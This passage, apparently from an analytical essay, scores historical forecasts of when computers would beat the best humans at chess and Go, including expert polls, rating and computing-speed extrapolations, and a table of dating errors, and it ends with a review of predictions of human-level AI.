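The median avoids this problem. It is the 22nd of the 43 answers when they are put in order, with every "never" at the end. An answer near the end has the same effect whether it is 2050, 3000 or never. In the five-answer example, the median is 2000 both before and after Levy's imagined change of mind. If more than half of a group says "never", the median is also "never", which fairly describes the group's view.

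In the Edmonton poll, the mean was later than the median even though it excluded the latest answers. As with the individual forecasts, there was no limit on how late an answer could be, and a few very late dates raise a mean a lot. Excluding the latest answers made the published mean too early as a summary of all 43 opinions, but it was still eight years later than the real event.

Even a median treats "never" as a very late date, but people can mean other things by it. Newborn remembered that at every stage of progress somebody said programs would never get any better, which he attributed largely to grandmasters "defending their turf". Others may mean only that they can't imagine a computer winning in their lifetime. A poll could instead have asked for the probability of a computer win by 1995, 2000 and 2010. A skeptic could then have answered 0%, 5% and 10%, and the pollster could have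 averaged everyone's answers.

### The same question on Usenet, 1993

In March 1993 Whitley put the Edmonton question to readers of rec.games.chess, a Usenet discussion group. Eight people gave a date for a champion-level program or a match win, or said it would never happen. Their answers, from earliest to latest, were early 1994, the end of 1995, 1996, 2003, 2008, 2010–2020, 2020 and never. The median lies between 2003 and 2008, later than the Edmonton median even though the event was four years closer. Eight volunteers are too few to show that opinion had shifted, and all of them could see the Edmonton results in Whitley's message before they replied.

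One of them had money at stake. In 1985 Steven Edwards bet $50 that a program would reach a US rating of 2,400 by the end of 1990, and Hans Berliner's program Hitech did so about a year early. Instead of collecting, Edwards bet double or nothing that a program would reach world champion level by the end of 1995, either in rating or by winning a match. Judged by the 1997 match, his forecast was two years too early.

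Hyatt's answer is the most informative because he had also taken part in Edmonton, where he said 2000. He now said 2010 to 2020. His reason was the isolated passed pawn, a problem he had been puzzling over for a couple of years. A passed pawn has no enemy pawns that can block or capture it on its way to becoming a queen, and an isolated one has no friendly pawns beside it to protect it. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game and sometimes gets captured. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program, Cray Blitz, could not, because the answer depended on slow maneuvers by both sides that were too long for its search to reach. Two weeks earlier, Cray Blitz had created one of these pawns from a solid position, tied up its pieces defending it, and been lucky to draw. Hyatt had also seen a program keep a rook on the seventh rank, usually an excellent place for it, when there was nothing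 there to attack and the rook was needed elsewhere.

In 1993, Hyatt reasoned that because general rules have exceptions, they would get programs past masters and perhaps International Masters, but Kasparov and Karpov would survive the tactics and win on judgment. His 1989 forecast had been 3 years too late, and his new one was 13 to 23 years too late. He had learned more about the weaknesses of chess programs since 1989, and the extra knowledge made his forecast worse. Newborn, looking back after Kasparov's defeat, also observed that rules have exceptions but drew the opposite conclusion. He said the rule against putting a knight on the edge of the board is right perhaps 98% of the time, and a program that always obeys it will miss the exciting exceptions. But he thought a machine that looks at enough possibilities will find them anyway, so a faster program eventually catches up with a cleverer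 one.

Hyatt thought that Kasparov was at most 200 to 300 rating points above the best programs, and that they would take another 17 to 27 years to close the gap. His forecast implies that progress would slow to at most about 18 points a year, less than half the rate of around 40 a year that the best machines had averaged over the previous few decades.

### A game or a match?

Whitley's readers soon noticed that "defeat" could mean winning one game or a match. Whitley replied that he had copied the question exactly from the book and took it to mean a match. Hyatt said that the people polled in Edmonton had understood it that way too. He said the question avoided the phrase "become world champion" only because FIDE would never have let a computer play for the title. But Hyatt was only one of the 43 respondents, and some of the others may have had a single game in mind.

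For a player 200 to 300 points behind, these are very different tasks. The Elo formula gives that player between three and five points from twenty games, so an occasional win is likely and a match win is nearly out of the question. Three Usenet readers gave separate answers for each:

| Who | First game | Match | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don Wedding | 1996 | 2020 | 24 years |
| Roy Eassa | 1993 | 2003 | 10 years |
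| Paul Rubin | 1996 | never | none |
| What happened | February 1996 | May 1997 | 15 months |

Wedding and Rubin correctly predicted the year a computer would first win a game against the champion. Wedding expected a match win to take another generation, but it came little more than a year later. Two or three newsgroup posts are weak evidence about experts in general, but they are among the few numerical forecasts of the time between a computer's first win against the champion and its match victory, and both estimates were far too long.

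Rubin answered "never" because Rubin expected that once a champion had lost a game and could see that machines were still improving, no champion would agree to a match. This reasoning had nothing to do with the strength of programs, so grouping the answer with those of the skeptics would misread it. The prediction was also wrong, since Kasparov lost a game in 1996 and returned to play a full match the next year.

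The ambiguity changes the errors in the Edmonton poll by only a year, because the two events happened so close together. It matters much more for working out what the respondents believed, since someone like Wedding would have answered 1996 or 2020 depending on how he read one word.

### A show of hands on Go, 2012

Thompson told his story about the chess poll at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of Alan Turing's hundredth birthday. During a panel discussion, someone asked him when computers would beat the best people at Go. He described how wrong the optimists had been about chess and gave a very pessimistic forecast for Go. The moderator then polled the audience by a show of hands, starting at 90 years and coming down in steps of ten. A fair number of people chose ten years. One man raised his hand for less than ten, and the audience laughed. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less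 than four years later.

The vote is poor evidence that only one person in the room was right. The moderator didn't explain whether "ten years" meant "within ten years" or "about ten years from now". If it meant "within", everyone who raised a hand at ten years was right too. If it meant "about", someone who expected a win in seven or eight years could reasonably have raised a hand for ten and lowered it for "less than ten". The reactions in the room suggest that people understood the question differently. Starting at 90 years may also have made long waits seem normal.

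Many people never raised a hand. Some may have thought that computers would need more than 90 years to win at Go, and others may not have wanted to guess in public. This is worse than the problem of "never" answers, because the abstentions can't be told apart and there is no count of the hands at each step, so the vote has no median. The voters also may not have been the most eminent people in the field. The organizers expected 33 winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, but it is unclear how many of them voted or for what, and the award is rarely given for work on Go.

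The man who chose less than ten years said he simply believed the problem would be solved, and mentioned progress in analyzing facial expressions, which has no obvious connection with Go. His answer was correct, but nothing he said suggests that he had foreseen how a program would win.

Thompson probably influenced the result. He spoke first, he had built a champion chess machine, and he presented his story as a lesson about optimism. People who were unsure had good reason to defer to him, and disagreeing meant doing so in front of colleagues. But his own chess forecast had been 14 years too late, so his story could just as well have been a warning against pessimism. If he was referring to the Los Angeles answers, the group he was warning against had forecast more accurately than he had.

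Nobody polled the audience before he spoke, so we can't tell how much difference he made. The moderator could have found out by collecting written answers first and then taking the show of hands. Much of the pessimism was surely there already, since Coulom's predicted date for Go was also years too late, and he gave it to a reporter, without an audience that might ridicule him.

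## Extrapolations from ratings and computing speed

Most people in these polls named a date without showing a calculation, but a few forecasters did calculate. Some plotted the best program's rating against the year and extended the line until it reached the world champion's rating. Others estimated how many rating points a program gains when its computer doubles in speed, and applied that figure to a planned faster machine.

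Forecasters can extend the trend in ratings by year without a theory of why programs improve, assuming only that the pace will stay the same. Forecasts based on computing speed attribute the improvement to faster machines, but they require estimates of both how many rating points a doubling of speed adds and when the faster machines will arrive. Either estimate can be badly wrong even if the other is right.

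### Chess ratings by year

*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) dates the first such graphs to 1978, when Gillogly plotted playing strength against computing power. Newborn independently compared programs' tournament results with the number of positions they examined in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move. Levy later plotted the best programs' results over time.

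In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, Levy (1986) extended a line through results from 1967 to 1985. ("Brute force" means searching every move.) Two accounts give different dates for his prediction. Whitley, citing Levy and Newborn's 1991 book in the newsgroup thread by Phelps and Whitley, wrote that the line reached world champion level in 1994. But Levy wrote in HuffPost UK that the article had predicted that a program would first win a match against a reigning champion in 1997.

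Both could be accurate, since Levy might have expected a program to reach the champion's level in 1994 and win a match three years later. But 1994 is the safer date to score, because Whitley was writing before anyone knew the outcome, whereas Levy was recalling a success thirty years afterwards. The error is −3 using 1994, or zero if Levy's memory is right.

A rough reconstruction of the line shows that small changes in the target rating can move the predicted date by years. Hsu and colleagues date the first program of average tournament strength, about 1,500, to 1966, the first above 2,000 to 1979, and the first above 2,200 to 1983. Those points lie close to a line that rises by 41 points a year and reaches 2,700 in 1995, 2,800 in 1997 and 2,850 around the end of 1998. The two accounts of Levy's forecast differ by three years, or about 120 points on this line, so different assumptions about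 a champion's strength could explain the gap. The target rating also changed over time, since Kasparov did not reach 2,800 until 1990.

Computer chess ratings rose at a similar rate over a longer period. *Agony to ecstasy*, by the roboticist Moravec (1998), shows them rising from 800 in 1956 to just over 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year.

Levy's forecast would have been much more accurate if he had followed his own graph instead of answering 2014 at Edmonton. Deep Thought was already ahead of the trend by then.

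### The value of one more ply

Heinz describes two experiments in which Ken Thompson measured how much searching deeper improved Belle's play by having it play against itself. In 1982, each version of Belle played 20 games against a version that searched one ply deeper, from three plies up to eight. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which fits a gap of 241 rating points. The average gain was 246 rating points per ply. In 1983, Thompson and his colleague Joseph Condon had every version from four plies to nine play every other, and the average gain was 217 rating points per ply.

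Searching one ply deeper takes about six times the work, or about 2.6 doublings of speed. A gain of 200 points a ply is therefore about 77 points a doubling, and Thompson's two averages come to 95 and 84 points a doubling. Newborn had already suggested 100. Condon and Thompson found that ratings rose more slowly than that once Belle searched deeper than existing programs. Thompson recalled in 2005 that the curve was bending, but Belle was still on the steep part, so he couldn't tell where the curve would level off.

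The matches were too short to show even that much. A score of 16 out of 20 has a standard error of nearly 100 rating points, so a real drop from 240 points a ply to 170 could easily go unnoticed, and luck could easily produce an apparent one. Other researchers repeated the experiment with their own programs and had the same problem:

| Program and year | Average gain | Games per match |
|---|---|---|
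| Belle, 1982 | 246 points a ply | 20 |
| Belle, 1983 | 217 points a ply | 20 |
| TechMate, 1988 | 156 points a doubling | 32 or more |
| Hitech, 1990 | 195 points a ply | 16 |
| Zugzwang, 1994 | 109 points a doubling | 50 |
| Phoenix, 1996 | 228 points a ply | 20 |
| The Turk, 1997 | 200 points a ply | 80 |

Heinz calculated that an experimenter needs at least 1,000 games a match to detect diminishing returns reliably. He then ran 17,150 games between versions of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. Haworth (2002) tabulates the results with 3,000 games in every match. The sixth ply added 159 rating points, the ninth 134 and the twelfth 84. Fritz's plies are not quite comparable with Belle's, because Fritz cut some lines short and extended others, but the gain per ply clearly declined within Fritz.

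Draws account for most of the decline in the advantage from searching one ply deeper. When Fritz searching six plies played Fritz searching five, the deeper version won 56% of the games, drew 31% and lost 13%. At twelve plies against eleven, it won 35%, drew 53% and lost 12%. The shallower version lost less often at the greater depths but didn't win more often. Draws also limit how high a rating can go. Regan (2014) points out in *The New Chess World Champion* that if a player rated 2,800 can draw just one game in 50 against a program and loses the rest, the program's rating can't exceed 3,600.

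All these experiments may exaggerate how much speed helps against people. A copy of a program that searches one ply deeper finds nearly everything its opponent finds, plus a little more. A human opponent notices different things and may know about weaknesses that both copies share. Heinz notes that researchers had not settled how far to trust rating gaps from such games.

Even so, 200 points a ply became a rule of thumb. In 1993 Richard Title, a contributor to Phelps and Whitley's thread, used it to answer someone who hoped that a home computer with the new Pentium chip might beat Kasparov. Title estimated that the chip was about four times as fast as its predecessor, which was not quite enough for one extra ply, so a program rated 2,400 would reach 2,600 at best.

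### Deep Thought's successor

Hsu and colleagues applied the same rule to a much larger increase in speed. In October 1990, Deep Thought examined about 750,000 positions a second and had performed at a rating of just over 2,600 since reaching that speed. The team was designing a chip that would search at least three million positions a second, and planned to run 1,000 of them together. Allowing for work lost in coordinating the chips, they expected the system to search more than a billion positions a second.

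A thousandfold increase in speed adds 3.9 plies, because 6 to the power of 3.9 is about 1,000, and at 200 points a ply that is about 770 points. The increase is 1,333-fold with the team's exact speeds, which gives 4.0 plies and 800 points. The team therefore forecast a rating of 3,400 if the relation between speed and strength held. They wrote that speed alone would allow "a serious challenge to the world champion", and that with other planned improvements the machine would win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

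Their figures implied a stronger forecast than their wording did. They put a rating of 3,400 at 500 points above Kasparov's record, and a player with a 500-point lead can expect to score 5.7 in a six-game match. At Edmonton the year before, Hsu had also given 1994 as the date, so 1992 may have been the earliest date he thought possible.

A lower estimate of the rating gained from extra speed was available at the time. Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, considered how strong a machine could be built within five years of 1990. He noted that a simple extension of Thompson's results gives only about 40 points a doubling above 2,500, or about 100 points a ply, half the usual figure. His proposed machine was even faster than the one Hsu's team had in mind. Better chips would make it 30 times as fast as Deep Thought, and running about 1,000 processors together would multiply its speed by another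 250, to 3.75 billion positions a second. That is almost 13 doublings from a starting speed of 500,000, so the estimated rating was near 3,000. Robinson called this "world-class playing strength" but warned that the best grandmasters might still defeat such a lopsided player through deep positional play.

Deep Blue's 1997 match allows a rough test of the two values. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, 267 times as many as Deep Thought. That increase equals 8 doublings of speed, or 3.1 more plies of search depth.

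| Machine | Positions a second | Rating at 200 points a ply | Rating at 40 points a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, 1990 | 750,000 | 2,600 (starting point) | 2,600 (starting point) |
| Successor planned for 1992 | 1 billion | 3,400 | 3,015 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 3,220 | 2,920 |

To compare these numbers with the match result, we need Kasparov's rating on the same scale. Deep Thought's rating came from the US Chess Federation, whose ratings tend to be higher than FIDE's. Hsu and colleagues treated Kasparov's record rating as 2,900 when his FIDE record was 2,800, so they presumably added 100 points to convert it. His FIDE rating was again about 2,800 in May 1997, or 2,900 on their scale. Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win corresponds to a 58-point lead over Kasparov, or a performance rating of about 2,960.

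The 40-point value therefore comes within about 40 points of the result, and the 200-point rule overshoots by about 260. With a standard error of about 100 points, the match is good evidence against 200 points a ply, but its result is too imprecise to distinguish 40 points a doubling from, say, 30 or 50. If the conversion between the two scales is wrong and Kasparov should count as 2,800, the 200-point rule overshoots by about 360 points and the 40-point value by about 60. Speed may have been worth less than 40 points a doubling, because the team had also spent seven years improving how the machine evaluated positions.

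The 1992 date was wrong because the planned machine didn't exist by then, not because of the 200-point rule. Even at 40 points per doubling of speed, the machine would have been rated 3,015, about 115 points above Kasparov, which would have made it the favorite. The team had planned ten doublings in about two years, but achieved eight between August 1988, when Deep Thought reached its full speed, and May 1997.

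The 200-point rule would have given the wrong date even if the schedule had been accurate, though. To gain the 300 points that separated Deep Thought from Kasparov, a machine would have needed to search about 11 million positions a second if each extra ply added 200 points, or 136 million if each doubling of speed added 40. If speed had grown steadily at the pace the team achieved, a little under one doubling a year, it would have passed 11 million in late 1992 and 136 million in late 1996. The rule and the schedule were both wrong, and either mistake alone was enough to produce a date of 1992.

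At 40 points per doubling, slightly less than one doubling a year adds about 37 points a year. This is close to the pre-1985 rating trend of 41 points a year, so the two methods agree fairly well once the inputs are right. Moravec's figures give more points per doubling. He attributes the rise in ratings especially to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore, which is 23 doublings. Dividing 1,900 points by 23 gives about 82 points per doubling. But that average includes the early years, when each ply was worth more, and gains that came from better ideas and stored openings rather than speed.

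Thompson made the opposite mistake about hardware. In the early 1980s he estimated, from what he later called a very rough calculation, that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class. Hsu and colleagues expected a machine searching a billion positions a second to reach 14 or 15 plies. Deep Blue was about a fifth as fast, which loses about one ply, so by their figures it would have searched 13 or 14. Thompson's threshold was about right, but his date was 14 years too late. Belle already searched 8 plies, so it needed 4 or 5 more, which would take between 10 and 13 doublings in speed. If he assumed a doubling every two years, that would take 21 to 26 years from 1981, not far from the 25 to 30 he gave. Hsu's team got there sooner by designing chips for chess and running hundreds of them at once.

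The rating gain from doubling computing speed continued to fall after 1997. Regan wrote in 2014 that people had put it at 50 points ten years earlier and now thought it was closer to 30. Doubling the number of processor cores gave a chess program only 60 to 65% of the benefit of doubling the speed of each core.

Regan also applied this reasoning to Go, but he rejected the result. He recalled an estimate that Go has 25 of the 200-point class units between a beginner and the champion, compared with 11 in chess. Computers had reached about 14, and at about nine years a unit they would need another 99 years to master Go. He objected that chess programs had also gained from better algorithms, sometimes in jumps. Two days later he added that neural networks trained on professional games had recently made such a jump in Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than fifteen months later.

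### Go grades by year

Until Monte Carlo tree search arrived, computing speed was of little use for forecasting Go, so forecasters mostly tracked programs' playing grades. Faster processors hardly improved Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

They watched the program Zen most closely. It played people on KGS, an online Go server that grades its players. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen's grade as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012.

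Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, reports that in 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. That gives 2015, one year too early. Brundage doesn't say what rate Yamashita used, but the grades of the Go program Zen lead to much the same answer. Zen had gained three grades in two years. If the best professionals were about five grades above its rank of 4 dan, it would have caught up with them at that rate in a little over three years.

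Yamashita's forecast is good evidence for the method because it was a calculation made in advance, but it was also somewhat lucky. Brundage notes that progress on KGS slowed afterwards, so the same calculation made a year or two before AlphaGo would probably have given a later date. Programs then improved quickly again in the weeks before DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs were improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. Counted from the book's publication, that is 2024, eight years too late. Another calculation, made after AlphaGo had won, used the same rate but started from Zen's 5 dan in 2012. It assumed that the best player in the world was slightly less than five stones stronger than a 5 dan player, with an uncertainty of one or two stones, which gave a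 date of about 2017.

The whole difference can come from how the forecaster treats professional grades. Computer-go.info counts each professional grade as a third of a stone and places a 1 dan professional at 6⅓ on the amateur dan scale. The eight steps to 9 dan professional then add only 2⅔, so the best professionals are at about 9 dan amateur, four grades above Zen in 2012. If the forecaster instead counts every professional grade as a full amateur grade, the best professionals are at 14⅓, more than nine grades above Zen. At one grade a year, the forecast moves from 2016 to 2021. Bostrom may not have reasoned this way, but it is an easy way to arrive at a forecast of a decade.

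The rate of improvement is uncertain too. Zen gained 1.3 grades a year from 2009 to 2012, but earlier programs had improved more slowly. At the end of 1997, three trainee professionals in Taiwan each gave the leading program, Handtalk, an eleven-stone handicap, and Handtalk won two of the three games. Computer-go.info's conversion puts that at around 6 kyu. Programs then gained ten grades in about fourteen years to reach Zen's 5 dan, or 0.7 a year. The table shows when a program that was 5 dan in 2012 would have caught up with the best professionals.

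| Distance from 5 dan to the best professionals | 0.7 grades a year | 1 grade a year | 1.3 grades a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grades | 2018 | 2016 | 2015 |
| 5 grades | 2019 | 2017 | 2016 |
| 9⅓ grades | 2025 | 2021 | 2019 |

Levy's forecast of 2035 is ten years later than the latest date in the table, so he must have expected progress to slow sharply. Coulom's guess of about 2024 requires both the slowest rate and the widest professional range.

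A forecaster in 2012 could have checked that range against handicap games, which directly measure the distance to professionals. In March 2012 Zen beat a top professional after receiving a four-stone handicap. One game is weak evidence, but Zen would have been very unlikely to win it if the true distance had been nine stones. In 2014 professionals were still giving the best programs four stones. A forecaster who redid the calculation from that handicap, at one stone a year, would have predicted 2018, which was two years too late but much closer than Coulom's 2014 answer.

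Go players who followed Zen's rise didn't necessarily assume it would continue at the same pace. In the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, one player observed that Zen had reached 1 dan only about two years earlier, called the progress "stunning", and guessed that programs would surpass humans in "maybe 10 years". At the pace the player described, two grades a year, Zen would have needed less than five years, even with the widest professional range in the table. In Althofer's thread *Provocative Question* on the same forum, another player guessed about five years "at least".

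Counting grades also leaves out changes in hardware and effort. Computer-go.info records that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops. Eleven months later, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. Extrapolating from Zen's grades assumes that the resources behind the best program will keep growing at about the same rate. That assumption failed when DeepMind began working on Go, though people still dispute whether AlphaGo was far above the trend.

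By 2016 the speed method also worked for Go, and Brundage tried it ten days before the match with Lee Sedol. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo at two seconds a move on different amounts of hardware. Its rating rose from about 2,200 with one graphics chip to more than 3,000 with 280. Brundage extended the curve to the equivalent of five minutes a move, which was closer to match conditions, and got a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. He warned that extra hardware might help less at higher skill levels, and he expected DeepMind to improve the program too. AlphaGo's 4–1 win fits a lead of 241 points over Lee, but we can't tell from the match how much of its strength came from longer thinking time and how much from five months of further work on the program.

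## How large the dating errors were, and in which direction

Missing by three years is a small mistake for someone looking forty years ahead and a large one for someone looking two years ahead. Dividing the signed error by the time that really remained makes the two comparable:

relative error = (predicted year − actual year) / (actual year − year of the forecast)

In a 1957 speech, Simon and Newell predicted 1967, which was 30 years too early. The actual wait was 40 years, so their error as a fraction of the actual wait is −30/40, or −0.75. If we count from the printed version of 1958, it is −29/39, or −0.74.

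The table scores 23 forecasts of when a computer would beat the best human player, using 1997 for chess and 2016 for Go. Only one was exactly right, and it came from the 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the trend, which gave a date of 1997.

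| Forecast | Kind | Year predicted | Error in years | True wait | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | | | | | |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | judgment | 1967 | −30 | 40 | −0.75 |
| Newborn, 1981 | judgment | 1986 | −11 | 16 | −0.69 |
| Valvo, 1981 | judgment | 1991 | −6 | 16 | −0.38 |
| The Spracklens, 1981 | judgment | 1996 | −1 | 16 | −0.06 |
| Thompson, 1981 | judgment | 2011 | +14 | 16 | +0.88 |
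| mclure, 1981 | judgment | 2013 | +16 | 16 | +1.00 |
| Los Angeles, most common answer, 1981 | poll | 2000 | +3 | 16 | +0.19 |
| Levy, 1986 | extrapolation | 1994 | −3 | 11 | −0.27 |
| Berliner, 1989 | judgment | 1992 | −5 | 8 | −0.63 |
| Edmonton median, 1989 | poll | 2000 | +3 | 8 | +0.38 |
| Adams, 1990 | judgment | 1994 | −3 | 7 | −0.43 |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | extrapolation | 1992 | −5 | 7 | −0.71 |
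| Kurzweil, 1990 | extrapolation | 1998 | +1 | 7 | +0.14 |
| López-Ortiz, 1993 | judgment | 2022 | +25 | 4 | +6.25 |
| Usenet median, 1993 | poll | 2005 | +8 | 4 | +2.00 |
| Russell and Norvig, 1995 | extrapolation | 1997 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Go** | | | | | |
| Hut, 1997 | judgment | 2097 | +81 | 19 | +4.26 |
| Hsu, 2007 | extrapolation | 2017 | +1 | 9 | +0.11 |
| Yamashita, 2011 | extrapolation | 2015 | −1 | 5 | −0.20 |
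| Bostrom, 2014 | extrapolation | 2024 | +8 | 2 | +4.00 |
| Coulom, 2014 | judgment | 2024 | +8 | 2 | +4.00 |
| Bowling, 2015 | judgment | 2020 | +4 | 1 | +4.00 |
| Levy, before 2016 | judgment | 2035 | +19 | unknown | unknown |

The years for mclure and the Usenet median are midpoints, rounded down. The table leaves out forecasts about weaker opponents, such as McCarthy's about Levy, and the 2012 show of hands on Go, which has no median. Many other opinions are too vague to score. At a 1984 conference, according to the Computer History Museum, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts in other fields for the funder Open Philanthropy, lists imprecise wording first among the reasons it is hard to learn from them (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019).

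### Why averages mislead

A forecast can be too early by at most the actual wait, meaning the time from the forecast to the event, but it can be too late by any amount. The relative error, which is the error divided by the actual wait, therefore cannot fall below −1 but has no upper limit. Kasparov said that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. One did ten months later, so his error was more than 13 times the actual wait.

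Measuring errors as a fraction of the true wait pulls averages upwards. If the true wait is ten years, a forecaster who predicts five scores −0.5 and one who predicts twenty scores +1. Both are off by a factor of two, in opposite directions, but their average score is +0.25, which wrongly suggests a bias towards late forecasts.

For the nine chess judgments in the table, the size and direction of the error depend on which average is used. The median error is −3 years and the median relative error is −0.38, so the typical forecaster in this group was somewhat too early. The mean error is only −0.1 years because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. The mean relative error is +0.58, which suggests that the forecasts were much too late, but it would be −0.13 without López-Ortiz's forecast.

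The errors can also be measured by dividing the predicted wait by the true one. Simon and Newell's predicted wait was a quarter of the true one, and Hut's was about five times as long as the true one. By this measure their mistakes are similar in size, although their relative errors are −0.75 and +4.26. For the nine chess judgments, the predicted wait was on average (geometric mean) 0.86 of the true one.

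Relative error also depends heavily on the date of the forecast. Simon and Newell, Valvo, Hsu, Bostrom and Coulom all predicted a wait of about ten years, which was far too short in 1957, nearly right for Go in 2007 and far too long in 2014. Coulom's score is especially unstable because the event came so soon after his forecast. It is +4 against the Lee Sedol match, but +9 against AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, which fits the question he was answering more closely.

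### Judgments, polls and extrapolations

| Kind | Forecasts | Median error, ignoring sign | Median relative error, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 13 | 11 years | 0.81 |
| Poll | 3 | 3 years | 0.38 |
| Extrapolation | 7 | 1 year | 0.20 |

Extrapolations did best, even allowing for the fact that they were usually made closer to the event. Their median signed error is zero. But forecasters can discard an extrapolation when they dislike the result. Regan's arithmetic for Go implied a date of about 2113, which would have been the worst error in the table, and he rejected it. Others may have done the same without publishing the calculation.

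Like Hsu, Paul Hsieh named a good date but misjudged which kind of program would win. In the newsgroup thread by Phelps and Whitley, Hsieh guessed 1996 for chess, one year too early, and was willing to bet that the winner would not be Deep Thought or its successor. Hsieh expected a commercial program on better hardware to win.

Soon after Deep Blue's victory, Levy's *Crystal Balls: The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (1997) reviewed the previous two decades of chess forecasts, showing who had been right or almost right and by what margin. It compared the forecasts with two extrapolations, one from positions examined per second and one from the yearly gain in playing strength. Because the review goes back only two decades, it leaves out the forecasts of Simon, Newell and McCarthy. Levy also had a stake in the results, since he had extrapolated a date of 1994 himself and later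 answered 2014 in the Edmonton poll.

Levy used the extrapolations to ask whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov, but concluded only that it was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. If that is right, forecasts of a match win came true in 1997, but forecasts that a computer would be the world's strongest player may not have.

### Chess and Go

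The chess forecasts showed no clear tendency to be early or late. Of the 16, eight were too early and seven too late, and the median error was half a year early. Six of the seven Go forecasts were too late, with a median error of eight years. The geometric mean of the ratio of predicted to actual wait was 0.93 for chess and 2.9 for Go.

The difference is less impressive than it looks. Hsu and Bowling gave upper limits for Go, and AlphaGo won within both, so only four of the six late forecasts were wrong. Bostrom and Coulom wrote two years before AlphaGo's win, so they could not have been more than two years too early. Even if we count all seven forecasts and treat each as an independent coin toss, at least six would be late about 6% of the time. The forecasts were also not independent, because all seven errors depended on when DeepMind took up Go. If AlphaGo had won in 2021, the median error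 would have been +3 years, and three of the seven forecasts would have been too early.

The chess result is just as sensitive to the milestone. Some people prefer 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Kramnik. Using that year moves every chess error nine years in the early direction:

| Chess forecast | Error using 1997 | Error using 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 16 | −0.5 | −9.5 |
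| Number too early | 8 | 13 |
| Edmonton median | +3 | −6 |
| The Spracklens | −1 | −10 |
| Thompson | +14 | +5 |
| Median size of the four extrapolation errors | 2 | 10.5 |

Thompson looks like a pessimist when his forecast is measured against 1997, but a later benchmark date makes him one of the most accurate forecasters of the early 1980s and removes most of the chess extrapolations' advantage.

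In October 1997, someone in an online discussion suggested that Simon and Newell's prediction had arguably come true, 39 years after they published it. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, replied that it would take a few more years, because Deep Blue's team had built it specifically to beat Kasparov and it would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for a world championship. That objection has some force against forecasts that a computer would become champion, but much less against the Edmonton poll, which asked when a program could defeat the champion. For forecasts of that second kind, 1997 is the better date.

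### Which predictions survive

People remember predictions that turned out badly. AGIRecord, a website that collects AI predictions, has a field for why each one "is considered incorrect". For Kurzweil's chess forecast, that field contains an admission that the forecast was right, followed by a list of other things he expected in the 1990s that did not arrive on schedule. Anyone who learned the history from such a collection would overestimate the errors. The polls are a partial check on this bias, with a median error of 3 years, compared with 11 years for individual judgments.

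People tend to quote forecasts that were badly wrong, which probably exaggerates the size of the errors more than it changes their direction. Forecasts that were too pessimistic, such as Kasparov's "No way", are as quotable as those that were too optimistic, such as Simon and Newell's prediction of ten years. For the 1950s and 1960s, though, we have only the statements of a few prominent optimists, and no poll shows whether other researchers agreed with them.

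The table also contains fewer independent opinions than rows, because many of the chess forecasters knew one another. Hsu and Levy each appear twice, and both also answered the Edmonton poll. Three of the eight early chess forecasts date from 1989 and 1990, when Deep Thought had just started beating grandmasters, so all three may reflect the same news.

### The same question about human-level AI

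Researchers have studied predictions of human-level AI in a similar way, but without an agreed event to score them against. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, took 95 dated predictions made since 1950 and reduced each to a single year. These years were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions they treated as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. They also found little sign that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

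Armstrong and Sotala (2012) based their conclusion about experts on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they read as "expert" recorded how someone had reached a prediction. "Expert authority" was one of eight options, and it roughly meant relying on expert intuition without giving further reasons. An AI researcher who used a model therefore counted as a non-expert, and Kurzweil and Moravec appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and noted that Katja Grace could find it because the data were public.

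Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' fields. Among people working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Each group contains few predictions, but the corrected data still show the cluster of dates and no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the original finding about experts.

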